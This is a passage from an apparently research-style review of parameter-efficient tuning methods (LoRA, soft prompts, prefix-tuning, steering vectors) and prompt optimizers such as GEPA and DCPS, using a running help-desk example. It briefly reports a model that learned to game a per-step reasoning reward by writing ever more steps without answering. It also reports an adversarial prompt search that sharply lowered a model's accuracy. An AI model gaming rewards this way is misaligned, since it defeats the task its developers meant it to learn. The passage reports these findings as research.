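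Too much capacity can also do harm. *Structure Over Scale*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that raising LoRA's rank past a threshold in GRPO training made the model fail suddenly and not recover. The paper calls this rank collapse and says it occurs at moderate batch sizes and has no counterpart in the literature on supervised fine-tuning. It attributes the collapse to high-rank adapters, which let the optimizer earn rewards through degenerate solutions without coherent reasoning. Full fine-tuning had a milder version of the problem. Adapters with a more restricted structure and less than 0.6% of the parameters consistently beat both.

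A cap on capacity would sometimes raise the score if rank collapse is common, but Gernitis saw no collapse when training rank-256 adapters with GRPO and the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Switching to a reward for each step of reasoning made accuracy fall to about zero at every rank from 1 to 256 and under full fine-tuning, because the model learned to write more and more steps without ever giving an answer.

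### What developers use

Li and colleagues describe LoRA as the de facto standard for efficient fine-tuning, and *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is widely used in reinforcement learning for language models. Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's commercial training service, trains LoRA adapters and does not offer full fine-tuning. *LoRA Primer*, the company's guide for users, says that small ranks do as well as large ones in reinforcement learning. It also warns that people often keep the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly.

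The reasons for using adapters are practical. Li and colleagues estimate that fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes of memory, more than ordinary hardware has. Adapters avoid most of this, and one server can hold the original model once and switch between many adapters for different customers. They also save computation. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token, one N² to compute the output and two to work out the corrections. LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr, because it skips the correction to the large matrix and works on the thin ones. The ratio is

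(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

With N = 4,096, that is 66.7% of the cost of full fine-tuning at rank 1 and 68.2% at rank 32.

Using rank 32 instead of full fine-tuning therefore reduces computation by nearly a third, and dropping to rank 1 saves less than two more percentage points. A developer who serves thousands of adapters might still want smaller ones, since Morris and colleagues point out that a server can hold ten times as many adapters if each is a tenth of the size. Other developers have little reason to go below rank 32, which is Tinker's default and amounts to about 84 million trained parameters on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

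Suppose the help desk uses this default to train its search step, with a reward whenever the right manual page is among the ten returned. Ten thousand old tickets with eight attempts each would supply at most 80,000 bits. At two bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 168 million bits. Developers of commercial systems accept adapters in place of full fine-tuning, but these adapters have hundreds of thousands of times more parameters than the few hundred that a tight cap would allow.

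## Experiments with learned prompt vectors

### Prompt tuning

Developers can also adapt a model without changing its weights, by training part of its input. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers. Prompt tuning puts k extra vectors before the embeddings of the real input and trains only their k × d numbers. The trained vectors form a soft prompt, and they need not match the embedding of any token.

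The largest version of T5, a language model from Google, has embeddings of width 4,096. A soft prompt of 20 vectors therefore has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers, or 0.00074% of the model's 11 billion. Stored at 16 bits each, these numbers take up 1.3 million bits, while 20 ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take up about 300. Soft prompts seem to use little of this capacity. At the 0.19 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured on a small model, the 20 vectors would hold about 16,000 bits.

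*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on five sizes of T5, from 77 million weights to 11 billion. The experiments used supervised training on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with 100 vectors per task. Soft prompts fell short on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion weights, soft prompts matched even a version of full fine-tuning that trained on all eight tasks together. Each task's soft prompt had 409,600 trained numbers, about 27,000 times fewer than the model's weights.

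Lester and colleagues treated the two methods more evenly than some of the LoRA studies did. They ran 40 trials to find good settings for soft prompts and 37 for full fine-tuning on single tasks. However, they decided when to stop training each prompt using the same data on which they report its score, which probably raises the prompts' scores slightly.

Prompt length mattered less as the models grew. Most sizes of T5 needed more than one vector to do well, but the largest gave strong results with a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Going beyond 20 vectors added little at any size. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of efficient fine-tuning, the largest model performed equally well with 5 vectors and with 150. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers in the experiments on weights.

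How well soft prompts work depends heavily on what the frozen model already does. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps in text and mark them with special symbols. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on these models, only two of the five sizes worked well, and the mid-sized models often scored zero because they never produced a permitted answer. Extra pretraining on ordinary text fixed this. Full fine-tuning can easily remove the gap-filling behavior, so a cap on tuning capacity would have reduced performance far more on the original models than on the adapted ones.

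Restricting training to a soft prompt sometimes helped. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the largest model scored 66.8 on questions about school textbooks with a soft prompt and 54.3 with full fine-tuning. On the five other unfamiliar datasets, the two methods scored within two points of each other. Like the paraphrase tests, all of these tasks have short answers, so the results are mainly of historical interest and are weak evidence about long replies or procedures.

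### A space that many tasks share

If different tasks call for similar changes, a soft prompt has many more numbers than it needs. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, using BART-base, a model with 139 million weights. They trained a soft prompt of 76,800 numbers for each of 120 language tasks, with 16 or 32 training examples per task. They then trained one small network to compress the prompts of 100 tasks to 250 numbers each, and another to expand the 250 numbers into a full prompt. The expanded prompt had to resemble the original and perform well on its task.

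Finally, Qin and colleagues froze the expanding network and tuned only the 250 numbers. With new training data for the same 100 tasks, this recovered 97% of the performance of ordinary prompt tuning. On the 20 tasks that had not been used to train the networks, it recovered 83%.

Both figures, like the 90% in the intrinsic-dimension results, are ratios of raw scores, so they overstate the share of the gain. For example, if prompt tuning gets 80% on a yes-or-no task, a score 83% as high recovers only about 55% of the gain over guessing. The 97% is also misleading because the expanding network had already learned from those 100 tasks and holds information about them that the 250 numbers leave out. On the unseen tasks, the 250 numbers are a fair count, because the expanding network serves the same role as TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices. At 32 bits each, they take 8,000 bits.

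When Qin and colleagues built the shared space from classification tasks alone, it worked poorly for tasks such as writing text, and a space built from those other tasks worked poorly for classification. Random expanding networks also worked, but they needed many more numbers. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) later built a shared space of eight dimensions from the weights of fine-tuned models. A developer can therefore make each task's change very small by moving common knowledge into a shared component. A cap would have to count that component too, unless the developer fixed it before tuning began.

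### A limit on what prefixes can change

Prompt tuning adds vectors only at the model's input, while prefix-tuning trains separate vectors for every layer, which gives it more control. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that training only the input vectors significantly lowers performance.

Even so, prefix-tuning is strictly less powerful than full fine-tuning, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* The reason lies in attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. The token at position i gives position j a weight Aᵢⱼ, and its weights sum to 1. The output is

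tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and W is a frozen matrix. To get each weight, the model computes a positive score for how well the two positions match and divides it by the sum of the scores for all positions. A prefix vector s adds one more score to that sum but leaves the other scores alone. If the prefix takes a share λ of the attention, then

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − λ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − λ) tᵢ + λ W s

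Suppose a help-desk customer writes "it keeps jamming", and the attention weights from "it" are 0.6 on "printer", 0.3 on "cable" and 0.1 on "desk". A prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so "printer" still gets twice the weight of "cable". The prefix also adds a multiple of the fixed vector Ws to the output, and the customer's text affects only the size of that multiple. A longer prefix could change the output in more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input. This may help explain why soft prompts store so little per parameter.

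In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues took a small model that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order and tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning succeeded. With prefix-tuning, the model still attended to the smallest numbers first, and its output was not sorted at all. They concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a completely new one. They also note that training an equally small number of weights can be enough to learn a new task, so the difference depends on where the trained numbers are in the model.

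*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the equations apply to one layer at a time. A prefix in a lower layer changes the vectors that reach the layers above, and attention there can change in any way those vectors allow. This could not happen in the sorting model, which had a single attention head and so no higher attention layer. In tests on larger language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably and still gave poor results. It suggests that the weakness is instead a trade-off in length, because a short prefix has little influence on a long input and a long prefix takes attention away from the input. The limit holds exactly within a layer, but nobody has shown how much it restricts a deep model.

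### Why prompts can also approximate any function

Several other proofs seem to contradict this limit. Petrov and colleagues themselves designed a model in which one trained vector can determine the reply to every one-token input. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a one-token reply to each input, and a one-token prompt can select at most V of them. For V = 10, that is ten out of ten billion. A vector of width V can select any of the V^V, because each of its numbers can encode the reply to a different input token.

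Petrov proves in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. For functions that map one sequence to another, the model's depth must grow in proportion to the sequence length. Hsu and Lai prove a similar result in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) for one attention layer with random weights instead of pretrained ones.

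One difference is that the limit applies to whatever attention pattern pretraining has produced, while many universality proofs rely on specially chosen weights or architectures. Petrov and colleagues built their model to look up entries in the prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtains short prompts by replacing a standard component of the first layer with a special mathematical function.

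Hsu and Lai do not choose the weights, but in their proof the prompt supplies the whole answer. Their soft prompt makes the layer imitate kernel regression, a statistical method that estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known values at nearby points. The input only has to attend to the right part of the prompt, so the proof works even though a prefix cannot change how the words of the input attend to one another.

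These proofs also put no fixed limit on the prompt's size. In Hsu and Lai's construction, greater accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger numbers or a wider model, though a developer can increase one to reduce another. The information has to be stored somewhere, as it does when a single number encodes a whole dataset. A cap in bits would rule out most of these prompts. The theorems also don't guarantee that training would find a suitable prompt when one exists.

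Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful account for models with ordinary pretraining in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat the model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities for the tasks in its pretraining data and updates them as it reads. A prompt is then evidence about which task to do. It can work very well when the model already treats the task as possible, but some tasks can't be achieved with any prompt and require changing the weights.

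### One steering vector per layer

Steering vectors are simpler than prefixes. After a chosen layer, the developer adds the same trained vector s to the model's internal vector h at every position:

h′ = h + s

The vector shifts all the input to later layers, and its effect does not depend on how much attention weight it receives. Using one vector per layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, less than a twentieth as many as a rank-1 adapter.

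Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained such vectors by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and compared them with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning (*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, 2025). The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained and tested on the same dataset, and the share of the gain calculated from those scores.

| Task | Model | Untuned | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | All weights | Share for steering vectors |
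|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% |
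| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% |

The steering vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain in every case, but some of the untuned scores are suspiciously low. An answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, so a score near zero probably reflects wrong formatting more than an inability to solve the problems. Such a low starting score inflates the share of the gain recovered. The Instruct model had less of this problem, so its shares of 100% and 92% are better evidence.

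The scores for full fine-tuning are also uncertain. On MATH, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored seven points below the same model with steering vectors and nine below it with LoRA, which suggests that the settings for full fine-tuning were poor. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings. They also write that LoRA always closes the gap left by the vectors, but on MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA was still three points below full fine-tuning.

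In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer achieved over half the gain from full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Its main effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers put "To" at the start of the untuned model's answers, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Adding that one word therefore recovered nearly 40% of the gain from full training, and choosing it from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens takes about 17 bits.

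This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that much of the apparent gain in Qwen models came from undoing the effect of a chat template. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at most other layers helped both models. Several of them matched the full set of vectors when the models always took the most probable token, but none did when the models sampled each token according to its probability. Part of the full set's advantage may therefore come from making the models' choices less random, which a developer can also do by changing one setting.

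In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, code and following instructions, with models of up to 14 billion weights. They trained a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per layer to make the untuned model imitate it. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vectors did much worse at imitating teachers that had not been through reinforcement learning. As the teacher's behaviour moved further from the untuned model's, full fine-tuning did best, followed by LoRA and then fixed vectors.

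A fixed vector also worked poorly near the model's output. Cai and colleagues improved it there by letting its strength vary from token to token. Adding the same number of parameters without letting the strength vary did not produce the improvement, so varying the strength mattered more at those layers than the number of parameters.

A model gets much more information from imitating a teacher than from a pass-or-fail reward, so reinforcement learning alone might not find the same vectors. But these experiments show that the result of an unrestricted training run can often fit into a very small change. For example, a developer could train a full copy of the help desk's drafting model on resolved tickets, with no cap, and then compress most of the result into one vector per layer. A cap on the size of the final change would still allow this.

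## Experiments with instructions and demonstrations in pipelines

### Demonstrations and instructions

A developer can also tune a pipeline by changing only the text of its prompts, even without access to the model's weights. DSPy, which Omar Khattab and others introduced in 2023, started with demonstrations taken from the pipeline's own successful runs. From each run with a high final score, it copies the input and output of every model call into that call's prompt. At the help desk, one successful ticket would provide a demonstration of a search query, one of a reply and one of a check. Nobody has to write these by hand, but a run that succeeded by luck, or despite a poor search query, also supplies demonstrations.

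MIPRO, which Krista Opsahl-Ong and others introduced in 2024, searches for better instructions as well as demonstrations. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the second version, MIPROv2, with 18 proposed instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. MIPROv2 scores combinations of these on validation data (examples held back for comparing candidates). With this many options for each of the help desk's three model calls, there would be about 34 million combinations, and choosing one would take about 25 bits. MIPROv2 can try only a tiny fraction of them, so it uses a statistical model to choose which. In the *GEPA* tests, it ran each pipeline between 2,270 and 6,926 times.

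Two early studies, the MIPRO paper and *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* by Xingchen Wan and others (2024), found that optimizing demonstrations often worked better than optimizing instructions, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Wan and others also found that optimized instructions helped mainly when they contained something close to examples, and that demonstrations carried over to new data better than instructions did.

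Agrawal and colleagues' own results on GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, are more mixed. They used six benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer, and HoVer tests whether a pipeline finds all the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise rules about its output. In PUPA, a trusted model must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details. The other two are mathematics tests. The last column shows results for GEPA, their own optimizer, which changes only instructions.

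| Benchmark | Untuned | MIPROv2, instructions only | MIPROv2, instructions and demonstrations | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 51.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

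Adding demonstrations to instructions raised MIPROv2's average by 1.5 points, but only because of HotpotQA, where instructions alone gained nothing and instructions with demonstrations gained 20 points. On the other five benchmarks, instructions alone gained 4.9 points on average, and instructions with demonstrations gained 2.8. Allowing MIPROv2 to change more of the prompt therefore sometimes made the result worse. The experiment compared only a full set of demonstrations with none, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on HotpotQA a single demonstration would have produced.

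### Reflection on traces

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses a language model to work out from the record of a run what went wrong. It works as follows:

1. GEPA starts a pool that contains only the untuned pipeline, and sets aside some examples as a selection set.
2. For each example in the selection set, it finds the versions of the pipeline that score highest. It drops any version that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining leaders at random, favouring those that lead on more examples.
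3. It chooses one model call to improve, taking the calls in turn, and runs the pipeline on three training examples. It keeps the trace, which is all the text that the steps produced along the way.
4. A language model reads the call's current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the changed pipeline on the same three examples. If the average score rises, it adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.
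6. When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the selection set.

The leaders in step 2 are called a Pareto front. Suppose one version of the help desk is best at billing questions and another is best at crashes, with a slightly higher average. An optimizer that always edits the version with the best average would abandon the billing version and whatever is useful in its prompts. On four benchmarks with the open model Qwen3-8B, choosing from the Pareto front gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best version. An optional step called Merge combines two versions that have improved different model calls. It raised the average further on GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it on Qwen3-8B.

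GEPA produces long, specific prompts. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search named only the fields to read and the field to write. GEPA's version explains that the first search usually covers one part of the question and that the second should look for the missing part. It includes an example of a question about a region's population, for which the first search found only a small parish in the region. GEPA also has the prompt-rewriting model record niche facts about the task, so some of the training data ends up in the prompts.

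On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points on average and MIPROv2 gained 5.6, with about the same number of pipeline runs. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter, because MIPROv2's demonstrations take up a lot of space. Prompts that GEPA had optimized on Qwen3-8B still gained 9.0 points when Agrawal and colleagues used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. Much of their content must therefore be about the task rather than one model's quirks.

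Agrawal and colleagues think instructions have overtaken demonstrations partly because newer models are better at following instructions and analysing their own output. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, warn that such explanations are hard to test. Models, prompting habits and benchmarks all changed while researchers were developing these optimizers, so a method that failed in 2023 may have failed only because the models of the time could not carry it out.

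### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO ran each pipeline 24,000 times, and GEPA ran it between 1,839 and 7,051 times.

| Benchmark | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
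| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

In these runs, GRPO trained only a rank-16 LoRA adapter on all the large matrices, which has about 40 million parameters on a model of this size. GEPA therefore beat another restricted method, which doesn't show that a prompt can match unrestricted tuning. Agrawal and colleagues tested full fine-tuning once, on a simpler version of HoVer with two searches, and the learning curves showed a similar lead for GEPA.

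The GRPO runs may also have been weak, since they gained only one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 rollouts. The learning rate was ten times higher for the adapter than for full fine-tuning, which matches Thinking Machines Lab's recommended ratio, but Agrawal and colleagues chose the settings by trying several values manually. They also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in each training run, the adapter changed only 25 times.

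Feedback explains more of GEPA's lead over GRPO than capacity does. Two retrieval benchmarks, HotpotQA and HoVer, account for over nine-tenths of that lead. On both, GEPA received written feedback listing the articles the pipeline still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA led by an average of 0.7 points, including a six-point loss on AIME. At the help desk, the equivalent would be giving the optimizer the manual page that each failed search had missed. A reinforcement learning method that could use the same information might close much of the gap.

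Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA's whole budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA used most of its runs only to score candidates on the selection set, and it found its best prompts after between 79 and 737 training runs.

### A search with no reflection at all

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested whether prompt optimizers need this machinery, using a deliberately simple method called demonstration-conditioned prompt search (DCPS). DCPS shows a language model a few randomly chosen training examples and asks it to write a prompt for the task. It scores the prompt on a small, fixed set of validation examples, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and repeats the process with new training examples. The training examples do not go into the final prompt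 unless the model copies them, and DCPS never analyses a failure or edits an earlier prompt. Any gain comes from the model's general skill at writing prompts and from picking the best one.

Chen first applied this to StablePrompt, an optimizer that trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. DCPS is the same method with that model left untrained. On two groups of classification tasks, the two methods scored within half a point of each other (76.7 for StablePrompt and 77.1 for DCPS on one, 57.6 and 57.2 on the other). Training the prompt writer gained 1.8 points on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), 2.3 points on tasks with freely written answers, and 4.4 points on tasks where the optimizer must work out an instruction from examples. DCPS closed that last gap when it ran for 100 passes over the data instead of 30. On the classification tasks, DCPS ran no faster but cost about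 a third as much. It needs less memory because it trains nothing, so it could run on a cheaper processor.

Chen then compared DCPS with GEPA and MIPROv2 on the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, with the length of the tuned prompts in tokens.

| Benchmark | Untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA tokens | DCPS tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 2,105 | 591 |
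| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 1,254 | 259 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 2,309 | 460 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 1,180 | 270 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,330 | 227 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 984 | 337 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,527 | 357 |

DCPS matched GEPA's average with prompts less than a quarter as long and 55% fewer runs, and it cost 32% less. On Qwen3-8B it averaged 62.1 against GEPA's 62.5, capturing 96% of GEPA's gain. The share is calculated relative to GEPA because these experiments include no uncapped run.

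The tie depends on giving DCPS a larger budget on HoVer. DCPS scored only 45.7 there with the small budget it used on the other tasks, so Chen extended the optimization to 7,068 pipeline runs, about as many as GEPA used. With the original HoVer score, DCPS would average 59.6 and recover 86% of GEPA's gain. Each result also comes from a single run, and Chen warns that the equal averages hide opposite results on different tasks, with GEPA doing better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math and DCPS doing better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer.

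Even so, DCPS gained a lot from very little search. On HotpotQA it compared 20 prompts, and the one it chose recovered 79% of GEPA's gain. Specifying that choice takes less than five bits for someone who already has the candidates. A larger search of 6,120 runs raised the score from 59.0 to 63.7, close to GEPA's 65.0, but it did not help on Qwen3-8B. Chen suggests that reflection may be useful on this benchmark because it can identify which search or reasoning step failed, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of reflection from that of the rest of GEPA.

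The PUPA prompts show how extra length can do harm. DCPS produced a 742-character prompt with one general rule for removing personal details. GEPA produced a 6,074-character prompt with exceptions drawn from its training traces, and many of those exceptions did not apply to the test requests.

Agrawal and colleagues report an untuned score of 27.3 for Qwen3-8B on AIME-2025, while Chen reports 47.3. This 20-point difference is larger than any optimizer's gain on that benchmark in either paper. MIPROv2 lowered the score to 20.0 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and raised it to 58.0 in Chen's. Whatever caused the difference in untuned scores, perhaps the starting prompt or the settings, affected the results more than the choice of optimizer did.

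### Longer prompts and more tuned agents

GEPA and DCPS differ in too many ways for their comparison to isolate the effect of length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, come closer with a pipeline of five agents (model calls with separate roles) that answers questions about long documents. CEPO gives all five agents a shared prompt with rules for working together, in addition to each agent's own prompt. An existing optimizer tunes the shared prompt first and then the agents' own prompts. The usual choice was PE2, which normally edits only the separate prompts. Kim and colleagues compared the following set-ups on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long documents:

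| Prompts | Total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 226 | 54.1% |
| PE2 | 631 | 57.9% |
| PE2, longer prompts | 1,410 | 54.0% |
| PE2 with CEPO | 1,408 | 61.0% |

PE2 lost its gain when its prompts more than doubled in length, while CEPO did best at almost the same length, so length itself was not what helped. But Kim and colleagues lengthened PE2's prompts by running the optimizer for longer, so the loss may come from too much optimization rather than the extra words.

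CEPO also caps the shared prompt by instructing the model that rewrites it to keep it under 600 tokens. Kim and colleagues did not test CEPO without this limit, so nobody knows how much it reduced the gain. The pipeline still gained 6.9 points, so 600 shared tokens leave room for a useful improvement. The limit does not apply to the agents' own prompts, and because it is only an instruction to a language model, it is weaker than a cap that a program enforces.

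Restricting the optimizer in other ways also seemed to help. Kim and colleagues got their best accuracy, 61.0%, by tuning the shared prompt and only one agent's own prompt. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when they tuned all five agents' prompts, and to 58.6% when they tuned each prompt for four rounds instead of three. These comparisons use the same benchmark as the main result, so 61.0% is probably a little optimistic if Kim and colleagues used them to choose their settings. Still, the comparisons suggest that limiting how many prompts are tuned could sometimes raise the score.

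The shared prompt is partly specific to its benchmark. When Kim and colleagues applied the prompt tuned on MMLongBench-Doc to four other document benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 1.3 points over the untuned pipeline, compared with 3.6 points when they tuned on each benchmark separately. The transferred prompt recovered only 37% of the gain from separate tuning, though they call the loss negligible.

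A few added sentences can also greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for a prompt that still described the task correctly but lowered a model's score on AIME-2025. The resulting one-paragraph prompt contained the usual instructions and some trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

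### Searches that gained little

Some prompt optimizers barely improve pipelines. Kim and colleagues ran three well-known optimizers, PE2, ProTeGi and OPRO, on the five-agent pipeline with five document benchmarks. Without CEPO, the average gains were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 points respectively, and PE2 alone made the pipeline worse on three of the five benchmarks. Adding CEPO raised the average gains to 4.2, 3.2 and 1.9 points, so larger gains were possible than the optimizers had found on their own.

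Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, report more null results. They used a search similar to GEPA's and varied what the reflecting model reads, for example only failures, a mixture of failures and successes, or no examples. They tested nine such strategies on five datasets, optimizing single prompts rather than pipelines, and used Qwen3.5-9B both to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompts. In six of the nine runs on HotpotQA, the search ended with its starting prompt. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest score came from a run that kept the starting prompt, and reading only failures lowered the score by 3.1 points.

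Reading only failures nevertheless gave the largest average gain, at 8.0 points. Nearly all of it came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The gain averaged 1.5 points on the other four datasets. The jump may partly reflect the 4,096-token limit on each answer, since Zhou and Cheng counted answers that hit the limit as failures. If the untuned model often ran out of space, a prompt that made its answers shorter could raise the score without improving its mathematics.

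Their results also support Chen's view that much of the gain comes from selection. In two versions of the search, the model rewrote prompts without seeing any examples. When the search accepted the model's first attempt for scoring, the final prompt gained 1.4 points on average. When the search first tested several attempts on three examples each and discarded those that did not improve, the average gain rose to 4.5 points.

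### From validation scores to new data

An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring prompt tends to keep one whose score is partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each solves any given problem half the time. On 15 problems, the best of the 20 would score about 74% on average through luck alone. The effect is smaller in practice because all the prompts face the same problems, and a hard problem is hard for all of them. DCPS used 20 prompts and 15 problems on AIME. On GPT-4.1 mini, the winning prompt scored 80% on those problems and 48% on the test.

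On IFBench, Chen's winning prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test, a gap of 45 points. Luck explains only part of this gap, because the test contains types of rules that do not appear in the training or validation data. LiveBench-Math shows the effect of luck more clearly. Agrawal and colleagues built its validation and test sets by shuffling one pool of questions, so neither should be harder than the other, and Chen followed their protocol. When Chen tripled the number of runs, DCPS found prompts with higher validation scores and lower test scores. The gaps were 21 points on one model and 13.5 on the other. A cap on the number of trials would have improved the final system in this case.

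More searching does not always cause such a gap. On HoVer, the extended DCPS run raised both validation and test scores and kept them within 3.3 points of each other. The choice of validation examples also matters. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, validating on the first 15 problems on the list gave DCPS a prompt that scored 73.3% in validation and 46.0% on the test. A random sample of 15 gave 66.7% and 55.3%, and the full set of 45 gave 55.6% and 53.3%. Compared with the random sample, the full set produced a validation score much closer to the test score, but not a better prompt.

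Agrawal and colleagues repeated Wan and others' comparison of how well tuned prompts carry over to new data. This time, instructions evolved by GEPA showed a smaller gap between validation and test scores than prompts with demonstrations did. GEPA used most of its pipeline runs for selection, on up to 300 examples, which leaves less to chance than the 15 to 50 that DCPS used.

With a validation set of 30 old tickets, the help desk could choose a prompt that does much better on those tickets than it would on new ones. To measure how much a cap reduces performance, a developer needs tickets that weren't used to choose the prompt. Otherwise, the longer search will look better on the old tickets even if it has found nothing useful.

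### Choosing a model for each step

Replacing the model behind a step can change a pipeline more than rewriting its prompt. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) present LLMSelector, which leaves the prompts alone and chooses one of ten models for each model call. They tested it on three kinds of pipeline. Self-refine has a writer, a critic and a reviser. Multi-agent debate has three calls that propose answers and three that argue about them. Locate-solve has one call that finds a task in a table and another that solves it. Specifying which of the ten models handles each call takes about 10 bits for self-refine, 20 for multi-agent debate and 7 for locate-solve.

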